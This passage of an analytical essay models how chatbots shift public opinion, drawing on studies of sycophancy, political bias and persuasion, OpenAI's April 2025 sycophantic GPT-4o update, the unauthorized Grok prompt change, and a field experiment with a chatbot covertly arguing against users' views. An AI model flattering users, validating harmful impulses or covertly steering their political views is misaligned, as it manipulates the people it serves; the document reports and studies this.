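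A chatbot is therefore probably part aggregator and part broadcaster, and the averaging rule can represent the mixture. A share k of the chatbot's position is fixed, and the rest is the average of its audience's opinions, with equal training weights. If ties are mutual and equal and everyone has the same λ and β, the fixed part has the same long-run weight as a constant source with β replaced by kβ. In the rent-control example, with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.1, a full broadcaster had a weight of 19%. A chatbot that is half aggregator (k = 0.5) would have a weight of 10% and would shift the average opinion by 0.031 instead of 0.057.

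With λ = 0, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, any k above zero eventually brings everyone to the fixed position. Their results on training weights therefore hold in the long run only if the AI has no leaning of its own. X's instructions to Grok helped determine which side its explanations favoured, which suggests that some chatbots do have a leaning. To estimate k, researchers would have to measure how far a chatbot's answers move after its users' opinions change for an unrelated reason.

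## The view that a chatbot adapts to each user, and the evidence on whether answers agree

An aggregator gives everyone the same summary of what its audience thinks. A chatbot can also adapt to each user. If a landlord and a tenant ask about rent control and each reads a more fluent version of what they already believed, the chatbot has no single position s, and the equation for a constant source does not apply.

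### A source that mirrors each user

The extreme case is a perfect mirror, whose position for each person is that person's own current opinion. Putting xᵢ(t) in place of s in the averaging rule gives

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) [ (1 − βᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + βᵢ xᵢ(t) ]

The last term is a person's attention to their own view. A perfect mirror therefore has the same effect as multiplying all of a person's weights in the influence matrix W by 1 − β and then adding β to the self-weight, wᵢᵢ. This adds no new opinion to the network, but it can still change the outcome.

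When nobody is stubborn and everyone gives the mirror the same attention, the group reaches the same consensus as before, but more slowly. If some people instead use it more than others, the heavy users gain influence, because they listen less to other people, who still listen to them. Each person's new weight in the consensus is their old weight divided by 1 − βᵢ, rescaled so that all the weights sum to 1. If Ann alone gives half her listening to a mirror, the weights of Ann, Ben and Cal change from 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7 to 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9. The consensus falls from 0.471 to 0.367, closer to Ann's starting opinion of 0.

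When people are stubborn, a mirror increases disagreement. If λ is 0.5 for all three people, a mirror with β = 0.2 widens the long-run gap between Ann and Ben from 0.45 to 0.50. If the chatbot instead repeats the opinion each person started with, as it might if it relied on an old profile of the user, the gap is 0.53. This makes people more stubborn, raising λ to λ + (1 − λ)β.

Real chatbots presumably fall somewhere between a mirror and a broadcaster. Let g be the share of the chatbot's position that comes from the user:

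sᵢ(t) = (1 − g) s + g xᵢ(t)

If ties are mutual and equal and everyone has the same λ and β, this chatbot has the same effect on the average opinion as a part-aggregator with k = 1 − g. In the rent-control example, g = 0.5 lowers the source weight from 19% to 10%. Sycophancy therefore weakens a broadcaster's effect on the average opinion, but removes it only if g is 1. The two chatbots affect the spread of opinions differently, because an aggregator draws people towards the average and a mirror helps to keep them apart.

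### When private sources split a population

Personalized sources of information can permanently divide the population in a voter model. *Emergence of polarization in a voter model with personalized information* (De Marzo, Zaccaria and Castellano, 2020) gives each voter a source that adapts to that voter's past opinions. The model was meant to represent recommendation algorithms, but the same rule could describe a chatbot with a memory.

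Everyone starts with one of two opinions, chosen at random. At each step, a randomly selected person copies another person with probability 1 − β or their own source with probability β (λ in the paper). After each update, the odds that the source will express the person's current opinion are multiplied by c. For example, if c = 2 and someone has held opinion 1 after three more updates than opinion 0, the odds are 8 to 1 that their source will express opinion 1. If c = 1, the source is equally likely to express either opinion.

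A uniform source fixed at opinion 1 would eventually bring the whole population to that opinion. De Marzo and colleagues found that with private sources, small populations become unanimous and large ones stay divided. The table gives the approximate population size at which this changes, calculated from their formulas.

| Attention to the private source, β | Source that adapts almost at once (very large c) | Source that adapts slowly (c = 1.01) |
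|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 810,000 people | at least 10 billion |
| 0.2 | 10,000 | at least 330,000 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 52 |

In a small population, most people may come to hold the same opinion by chance before the private sources have learned much. The sources then all learn that opinion and act like a single broadcaster. In a large population, chance fluctuations mostly cancel, so about half the sources settle on each opinion and keep their users there. Slower adaptation leaves more time for one opinion to gain a majority.

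For a source that adapts almost at once, the formula implies that a β of about 3.5% is enough to divide 500 million people. But the model starts from an almost even split and lets everyone copy everyone else. With β = 0.1, a lasting division can't be more lopsided than about 56 to 44, so a population that started at 60 to 40 would presumably unite. The private sources also respond to a person's whole history, whereas a source that perfectly mirrored current opinions under the averaging rule, with λ = 0, would delay agreement but not prevent it.

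### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how much chatbots' answers vary by giving 25 language models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They scored pairs of answers for similarity of meaning, with scores near 1 for answers that mean nearly the same. Randomly paired answers to different requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

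That last comparison makes the similarity look more impressive than it is, because any two answers to one request share a subject and a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original data did so two to three times as often, so the shared subject and format don't explain all of the similarity. Neither study collected human answers, which might also be quite similar.

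The original study's best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated it with 15 newer language models, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. But answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and they could increase variety just by changing the prompt.

This research provides little evidence about opinions, because two essays on rent control can reach the same conclusion in different words, or disagree while sharing most of their words. Political tests are more relevant to models of opinion diffusion.

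### Do rival chatbots take the same political positions?

Language models' answers to general policy questions largely agree. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 language models a questionnaire that Swiss candidates fill in before elections, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All the models fell in a narrow region left of the parliament's centre. Average agreement was 92.3% among the 19 leading models and 88.6% between politicians of the same party.

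The percentages are higher than a simple measure of agreement would give, because the scoring formula squares the differences between answers. Two respondents would still score about 94% if one answered "yes" and the other "rather yes" to every question. The comparison with politicians is more informative, since both figures presumably come from the same formula.

Language models agreed much less on real decisions. Barmettler gave nine leading language models the official summaries for 48 Swiss referendums and asked for a yes or no vote on each. In German, Grok voted yes on only three and Mistral on eight, rejecting progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. GPT-5.4's votes matched the actual result 98% of the time and Grok's 60%. The comparison leaves out Google's Gemini, which refused to answer almost every question. A language model's position on the questionnaire did not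 predict which side it favoured in the referendums.

Before Sweden's September 2026 election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues had the language models behind six chatbots write essays, speeches and other texts on 107 policy proposals (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions. ChatGPT's model usually wrote balanced text, and most of its texts were neutral on 77 of the proposals. Grok's positions differed from the others' on migration, crime and gender. The table shows four of the widest differences, on a scale from −2 (against the proposal) to +2 (for it).

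| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |

The other five supported both introducing a third gender and repealing the existing law, an odd combination that the wording of the requests probably explains. A "neutral" request could ask for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already suggests the answer. With the neutral wording, no language model wrote a majority of its texts against any proposal. The differences between language models are therefore more reliable than their absolute positions. Another language model scored the texts, and people had not finished checking those scores when the paper appeared.

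Grok also differs from its rivals in other tests. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight language models on a scale from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal), and seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok scored −8, which was not significantly different from zero, and its answers varied far more between scenarios than the other models' did.

The Swedish results suggest that the averaging rule should treat several of the chatbots as one source on many issues, and Grok as a second, partly opposing source on migration and gender. ChatGPT's answers were more balanced, so its s would be nearer the middle.

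### Wording and language

A chatbot may give different answers to people who ask in different ways, though small changes of wording matter least. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine language models and found that paraphrasing a question rarely reversed the answer. The exceptions included questions about children's autonomy and the role of religion in politics, on which five of the nine models reversed their answers. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were the only pair to agree on every issue.

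Changing the form of the question has a larger effect. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), three ways of asking about the same issue produced the same political stance in only 48.9% of cases. The stances produced by a multiple-choice question and a prompt built around a quotation matched more often, in 75.8% of cases.

Users can also ask for one side of the argument. When Bruinsma and colleagues asked language models for a text on why a proposal was a bad idea, the models argued against it in 97% to 99% of cases. When asked why it was a good idea, the models argued for it in 83% to 93%. The user requested a one-sided text, so this isn't sycophancy, but the effect may be similar. If people mostly ask chatbots to defend views they already hold, the answers will largely reflect those views, whatever position the chatbot would take on a neutral question.

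A chatbot's answers can vary by language, which divides its audience into groups larger than the individual user. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT, Claude and Gemini how far they agreed with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages. The answers leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but to different degrees. On a 0-to-1 scale where 1 is fully pro-Ukrainian, the average position was 0.85 in Ukrainian, 0.77 in Swedish, 0.72 in Russian and 0.64 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

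Countries whose languages produced more Russia-leaning answers also tended to have more favourable public opinion of Russia, with a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries. Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training text, but did not trace any propaganda through that text. Answers that vary by language resemble the "narrowcast" of regional television more than a private message to each user, because people who ask in the same language receive the same position.

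Some chatbots are much more consistent across languages than others. In the Swiss referendum test, GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in all four national languages 98% of the time, and Mistral only 50%. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested 11 language models in 16 languages and judged that 14.5% of paired texts for and against a policy treated the two sides unevenly. The imbalance was in the same direction for all 11 models, so answers can vary by language and still share a bias.

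### Sycophancy, memory and personalisation

The tests above mostly leave out what a user has already told the chatbot, which can change its answer considerably. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which user statements like "I believe the answer is X" led language models to agree with wrong answers 63.7% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

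Many chatbots store a profile of each user and draw on it in later conversations, which tends to make them agree with the user more. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), adding such a profile raised sycophantic agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout did not change significantly with a profile, but it became 25% more sycophantic when given the user's conversations. Answers reflected a user's general outlook more closely only when the model could infer that outlook.

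A chatbot may not need a detailed profile to adapt to a user. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that in debates, basic demographic details were enough to make a Qwen model substantially more open to the user's opinion. First-person profiles had only a slightly stronger effect.

Sycophancy may also do more than reflect a person's views. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites earlier research in which sycophantic political conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Under the averaging rule, a chatbot that only repeated a user's opinion could not make it more extreme, because it would add weight to the opinion the user already had. The chatbot's position would have to be more extreme than the user's. Greater certainty, however, could work like a higher λ. *From Preference Data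 to Personalization* (2026) cites evidence that AI systems approve of users' actions more often than other people do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical, so some chatbots may well encourage people to go further.

### How far users and chatbots move each other

Few experiments measure how a chatbot and its user influence each other. For *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) recruited 266 American adults and gave each person one of 50 controversial topics. One group read a fixed statement opposing their view. The other two groups debated the topic for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to take the opposite side. In one of those groups, GPT-4o also had information about the participant's background, personality and opinions.

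The table shows the average results on a five-point scale. It counts changes in either direction.

| | Change in the person | Change in GPT-4o | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | none | | |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 | 3.46 | 1.71 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 | 3.54 | 1.65 |

People who talked to a chatbot changed their opinions slightly more than people who read the statement, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in either group. GPT-4o's position changed much more, typically from the side opposite the user towards neutral rather than to the user's view. Either party was especially likely to change position after the participant told a personal story.

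These figures allow a rough estimate of g. If all of GPT-4o's movement was towards the user, it covered about 34% of the initial distance in the standard version and 42% in the personalised one. In the rent-control example, those values would reduce the source weight from 19% to about 13% and 12% respectively. The reduction would be substantial, but GPT-4o would still be far from mirroring the user perfectly.

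The estimate is uncertain mainly because GPT-4o was defending an assigned position. If it drifted back to its usual opinion, and that opinion was closer to the user's, the experiment would count the drift as adaptation to the user. An ordinary chatbot also has no instruction to disagree, so it might start closer to the user's opinion. The three groups in the final analysis add up to 249 people, but the paper gives a total of 259.

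### Facts and values

Chatbots probably come closest to a broadcaster when people ask neutral questions of fact. Different chatbots even tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when language models answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In broader tests, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Checking one chatbot's answer against another's may therefore provide much less independent confirmation than it seems to.

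Users seem to influence a chatbot's answers more on questions of value than on questions of fact. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested language models that used stored memories of conversations in which users had expressed mistaken views. With one memory system, Zep, the sycophancy rate was 24.8% on moral questions and 8.5% on scientific ones. When the assistant had disputed the user's view in the earlier conversation, the rates fell to 15.7% and 3.6%. When the user had admitted the mistake, the rates fell sharply with every memory system.

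The difference between factual questions and questions of value is one of degree. Users can sway answers to factual questions by stating a belief first, as the 63.7% figure shows, and language models share many leanings on questions of value. Two people who neutrally ask what rent control does to rents will probably get similar answers. Their answers are more likely to differ if they ask whether rent control is fair, especially if the chatbot knows that one of them is a landlord.

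### Changes made from one point

A company can change a chatbot's answers for all its users at once, however much those answers normally differ from user to user. Two incidents in 2025 show how this works.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, released over 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes to its training, including an extra reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. It believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

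OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers felt that the chatbot's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and the company went ahead. By Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

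The update raised g for everyone rather than moving s. This single decision made the chatbot less like a broadcaster, because people with different views presumably got answers that were further apart. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that one default personality could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. It planned to let users choose from several, which would make answers vary more.

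The change to Grok was closer to a broadcast. On 14 May 2025, its account on X began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked about a player's statistics. xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, and that the change directed it to give a specific response on a political topic.

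The episode lasted a few hours, and Grok appeared normal the next day, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. xAI did not disclose the exact change or who made it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised safeguards to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. The company also published Grok's system prompts on GitHub. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an earlier incident in February.

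Neither incident lasted long enough to have much effect under the averaging rule, where the influence of a brief message fades once it stops. But both were easy to notice, because the answers were absurdly flattering or had nothing to do with the question. A small shift in the answers to political questions would attract fewer complaints and could last much longer. The audit of Grok's explanations on X found that a single line in its instructions was enough to favour one side. To detect such a shift, researchers would have to ask the chatbot the same questions regularly and keep the answers.

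## How many people a chatbot reaches and how far it moves them

The effect of a change to a chatbot's answers depends on how many people read them and how far those people change their minds. In the averaging rule, reach is the share of people whose β is above zero, and how far each of them moves depends on the size of their β. Recent surveys and experiments give rough values for both.

### Reach on a single question

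OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. According to the investment research site Sacra, an OpenAI product lead gave the same figure for ChatGPT in November. That is about one in seven people in the world, but most of them will never ask about rent control. A television bulletin shows the same item to its whole audience, while chatbot users mostly get answers to their own questions.

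Surveys by the Pew Research Center show how quickly the American audience shrinks as the subject narrows. Most of the figures below come from a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, described in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Pew's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* gives the exact shares for overall and daily use. The election figures are from October (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*), and the search figure is from December (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*).

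| US adults who... | Share |
|---|---|
| See AI summaries in search results at least sometimes | 77% |
| Use any chatbot | 49% |
| Use ChatGPT | 44% |
| Use a chatbot daily | 24% |
| Get news from a chatbot | 13% |
| Use a chatbot for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Ask a chatbot for suggestions on how to choose a candidate | about 3% |

The last row is calculated from *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), which reports that 40% of the people in the row above wanted such suggestions. More wanted to know candidates' positions (76%) or to check something they had heard elsewhere (71%).

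Television still reaches far more people with news than chatbots do. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people across its markets used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. The comparable figure for television is 52%. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. In the United States, Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* found that 9% got news from chatbots often or sometimes. Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that this use has grown since 2025.

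However, counting only news use probably understates a chatbot's reach. Someone who asks for help with a letter to a landlord may read a paragraph about rent control without thinking of it as news. People also read AI-written text without opening a chatbot. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found in May 2026 that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, and predicted that many more would see AI answers through Google. Those answers come from Google's own model, so they add to AI's overall reach but not to ChatGPT's.

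### How often politics comes up

Conversation records give a second measure of reach. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used data that Anthropic released on conversations with its chatbot in April and May 2026. Politics and public records made up about half a percent of American conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. The political share rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May, compared with states that voted later.

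The number of political conversations people have with a chatbot depends heavily on what counts as politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite Anthropic's figures for a week in late September. Elections and voting accounted for 0.51% of American conversations, while politics, public policy and social issues together accounted for 5.75%. Someone who has ten conversations a week would have about three political ones a year under the narrow definition and about thirty under the broad one. Both numbers are far below the number of nightly news bulletins in a year, and the conversations would cover many different issues.

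The Reuters Institute found that news use of chatbots was highest among people who already followed the news closely. It reached 16% on the far left and 15% on the far right, and was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. A chatbot's political audience seems to include many people with firm opinions, who may be harder to move. A model that gives everyone the same β would not account for this.

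### Experiments with chatbots told to persuade

Burn-Murdoch took the 20% weight in his simulation from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a language model told to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statement again. Three experiments covered 707 issues, 19 language models and more than 91,000 conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, people moved 9.4 points towards the position. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them 15.9 points.

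Some participants read a fixed 200-word message, which is closer to a broadcast than a conversation is. Conversation was more persuasive than the message, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. Giving the model information about the person added only 0.43 points on average, so most of the advantage came from the exchange itself rather than from tailoring the message to the person. In the averaging rule, conversation has a higher β than a fixed message but the same s.

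Opinions about well-known politicians moved much less. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) published an experiment in *Nature* with 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Each person exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. In Massachusetts, where the conversations were about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was above 10 points. A local vote on rent control is probably more like the Massachusetts measure, since fewer people have settled views on it.

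Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders under the same conditions. Ordinary people recruited online moved their partners by 4.7 points, champion debaters by 8.3, and AI by about 13. Under the averaging rule, a conversation with an AI that is trying to persuade counts nearly three times as much as one with an ordinary stranger. The ratio may be lower for a friend, because people are more likely to trust someone they know.

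The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Short answers in everyday use may therefore be much less persuasive than the conversations in these experiments.

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants. The averaging rule predicts this, because it moves each person by a fixed share of their distance from the source. A bounded-confidence model predicts that people whose opinions are too far from the source's won't move at all. The result is some evidence against applying that model to chatbots, but only for people who have already agreed to have the conversation. Bounded confidence may still affect whether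 people ask a chatbot at all and which one they use.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All those experiments brought people to the subject. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for an opportunity. They built a working chatbot, which ran on models from DeepSeek and Anthropic, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks:

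- One group used the normal chatbot.
- Another used a version that argued against the person's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- The third used the normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income at the end.

The researchers chose universal basic income because few people hold firm views on it and it is easy to raise in conversations about jobs and money. But after five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned, in about 3.4% of their conversations.

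The covert version raised support for the side it argued by 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The single open conversation raised it by 21 points. These figures measure how many people moved into support, which differs from the average change of opinion. On a five-point scale, the average change was 0.05 points for the covert version and 0.49 for the open conversation, or roughly 1 and 12 points out of 100.

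Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimated that people who did see the covert arguments moved about 2 points out of 100, far less than 12. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings saw more than twice as many persuasive messages as the third with the fewest, but did not move further. The covert conversations probably contained too little about universal basic income to have much effect. A typical one had 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in a typical open conversation.

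The covert version also differed from ordinary use because the chatbot was instructed to persuade. But it mentioned the subject only in passing, so it was weaker than a chatbot answering a direct question could be. A smaller test during the first four weeks is closer to a direct question. The researchers paid everyone to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some people a favourable account and others a balanced one. The favourable account shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for the covert arguments and 0.36 for the open conversation. The size of the effect thus seems to depend heavily on whether the user brings up the subject.

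### How long the effects last

Most of the effect of a single conversation fades, but some can last for months. The table gives the main results on a 100-point scale, except for the social media test, which used a different measure.

| Experiment | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| British political issues (2025) | 9.4 points | 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect left after a month |
| Trump or Harris (2024 election) | 2 to 3 points | About a third left after a month |
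| AI against human persuaders (2026) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points, or 14%, left after 5 to 10 months |
| Slanted account of social media (2026) | 0.168 standard deviations | 60% left after three weeks |

In the third experiment, the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

These results do not fit a single value of λ. Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, a shift shrinks by the same fraction in every step after the source stops. If 40% remained after one month, only about 0.01% would remain after ten. The 2026 follow-up found 14% remaining after a median of ten months, equivalent to losing about 18% a month. The experiments used different language models and issues, but a simpler explanation is that part of the change disappears within weeks and the rest lasts much longer.

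The fading also gives only an upper limit for λ, because the participants' unexposed friends would have helped to pull them back.

### How a broadcaster compares

The best-known measurement of a broadcaster's political effect uses the gradual spread of Fox News, a conservative American channel launched in October 1996. Local cable companies added it at different times, so by the 2000 election some towns had it and similar towns did not. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared voting in more than 9,000 towns and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more where Fox News was available. It estimated that the channel persuaded 3% to 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how the audience was counted.

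Later work found larger effects as Fox News grew. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used the fact that people watch a channel more if it has a low number on their cable system. Among viewers who watched Fox News more because of its channel number, an extra 2.5 minutes a week raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points. Under their model, the Republican share without Fox News would have been about half a point lower in 2000 and more than six points lower in 2008. The 2008 figure reflects a larger audience, a more conservative channel and years of repeated viewing. It is also more uncertain, because it depends on assumptions about how viewers choose channels and how their opinions develop.

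A chatbot that covertly took one side could have an effect of the same order as Fox News in its early years. If half of adults used it and their support for a policy moved by 1 percentage point, as in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, overall support would move by about half a point. But this compares support for a little-known policy with a presidential vote, and the 1-point estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Fox News also had up to four years to achieve its effect, compared with eight weeks for the chatbot.

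Vargiu and Nai estimate that campaign advertising realistically changes how people vote by less than one percentage point. One conversation with a persuasive chatbot has a considerably larger effect, but advertisements can reach people who didn't ask for them.

### From an experimental shift to β

As explained earlier, an experimental shift divided by the distance to the source gives (1 − λ)β. Take the experiment on universal basic income, in which the chatbot argued against each person's view. Suppose that people started 0.75 away, on average, from the position it argued for. The open conversation moved them 0.49 of a point on a scale that runs from 1 to 5, which is 0.49/4 = 0.12 on the 0-to-1 scale. The result is

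(1 − λ)β = 0.12/0.75 = 0.16

For the covert arguments, the shift is 0.05/4 = 0.0125, and dividing it by the distance of 0.75 gives β ≈ 0.017. Both the 0.75 and the chatbot's position at the very end of the scale are assumptions. If its position was more moderate, the distance was shorter and β was higher.

The 2025 experiments give a weight close to Burn-Murdoch's 20% for open persuasion. If people started in the middle of the scale, 0.5 from the position the language model argued for, a shift of 9.4 points gives a weight of 0.094/0.5 = 0.19. Burn-Murdoch's figure is therefore reasonable for a chatbot that is trying to persuade someone, but about ten times too high for one that only mentions a subject in passing.

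Calculating β requires λ for the same period. With a step of one month, the two rates of fading above give λ = 0.18 if shifts fade slowly and λ = 0.6 if they fade quickly. Dividing 0.16 by 1 − λ gives a β of 0.20 or 0.41 for a monthly open conversation. For covert arguments, β is 0.02 or 0.04 if the whole eight-week effect is counted as one month's. That assumption favors a higher β, although much of the exposure came in the last three weeks.

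These values apply to users. The value for the whole population is the user value multiplied by the share of people who receive that kind of influence. The next table shows what the constant-source formula gives with these population values in the rent-control example, where the average starts at 0.40 and the source is at 0.70. The calculation assumes that everyone hears users and non-users in proportion to their numbers.

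| Influence each month | Slow fading (λ = 0.18): source weight and long-run shift | Quick fading (λ = 0.6): source weight and long-run shift |
|---|---|---|
| 49% of adults receive covert arguments | 4%, 0.013 | 1%, 0.004 |
| 8% have an openly persuasive conversation | 7%, 0.020 | 2%, 0.006 |
| 49% have an openly persuasive conversation | 31%, 0.092 | 12%, 0.035 |

The source's weight is about 1% in the low case and about 31% in the high case. The high case is very unlikely, because half the country would have to spend several minutes every month reading arguments for the same side of the rent-control debate. Earlier examples gave the source a weight of 19%, so they too describe far heavier chatbot use than the surveys found.

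The low case is more plausible but also uncertain. The 95% interval for the covert effect runs from about zero to twice the estimate, and the weights would change almost in proportion to the effect. Because the effect fades slowly, the long-run shift in the first row is more than five times the one-month shift. If that is right, the shift in opinion should have grown gradually during the experiment. Velez and colleagues saw no clear growth in their weekly surveys, but those surveys were too imprecise to rule it out.

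None of the rows describes an ordinary chatbot that hasn't been instructed to persuade. Such a chatbot's position may be closer to the user's, which reduces the shift, and it may present several sides. But a user who asks directly about rent control will get a fuller answer than a covert mention. The social media test suggests that a slanted answer to a direct question could have a β between the covert and open values.

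### The case for small effects

Felix Simon, a researcher who studies AI and news, thinks chatbots are unlikely to influence elections much. He argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that political opinions are hard to change, that messages compete for very little attention, and that people discount information from sources they dislike. The experiments paid people to talk to language models, and he doubts they would do so unpaid.

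The field experiment supports much of this. People rarely raised political subjects, and those who do may be the hardest to persuade. Participants who received covert arguments were also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend, which suggests that a company that tried harder to persuade would lose some users. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct misconceptions about economics and found it less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. A company that moves s too far to one side could therefore reduce β.

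In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could stop after two exchanges and still receive their full payment, but they continued for seven on average. This suggests they were willing to talk to a chatbot, but they had already signed up for a paid study, and the researchers consider voluntary engagement perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion.

A stronger reply concerns the people who ask for advice. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that some chatbots recommended candidates before the November elections. About 3% of American adults wanted help choosing a candidate. This small group presumably includes undecided voters, and far fewer people can decide a close election. One reader of the Free Systems article commented that people tend to ask about things they are unsure of, so an answer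 they looked for may affect them more than one a researcher assigned them. Another reader used chatbots for local races and ballot questions that the news hardly covers, where few other sources counter what a chatbot says.

Both sides could be right about different subjects. A chatbot probably has little effect on how people feel about a president, whom they hear about constantly from other sources. It could have much more effect on a city's rent-control vote if many residents ask it about the measure and know little beforehand. To test this, researchers would have to let people ask their own questions, randomly vary which side the answers favor, and measure opinions again several months later. In the experiments so far, researchers have either chosen the subject or left the chatbot to bring it up.

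## How network structure changes the source's influence

The estimates in the last section assumed that everyone hears users and non-users in proportion to their numbers. In reality, people mostly hear friends, relatives and colleagues, and some people have much larger audiences than others. These patterns do not change a source's long-run weight if everyone gives the source the same attention and is equally stubborn.

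### Why equal attention makes the network irrelevant

Let hᵢ be the source's long-run weight in person i's opinion. Some of it comes directly from the source and the rest comes through the people i listens to:

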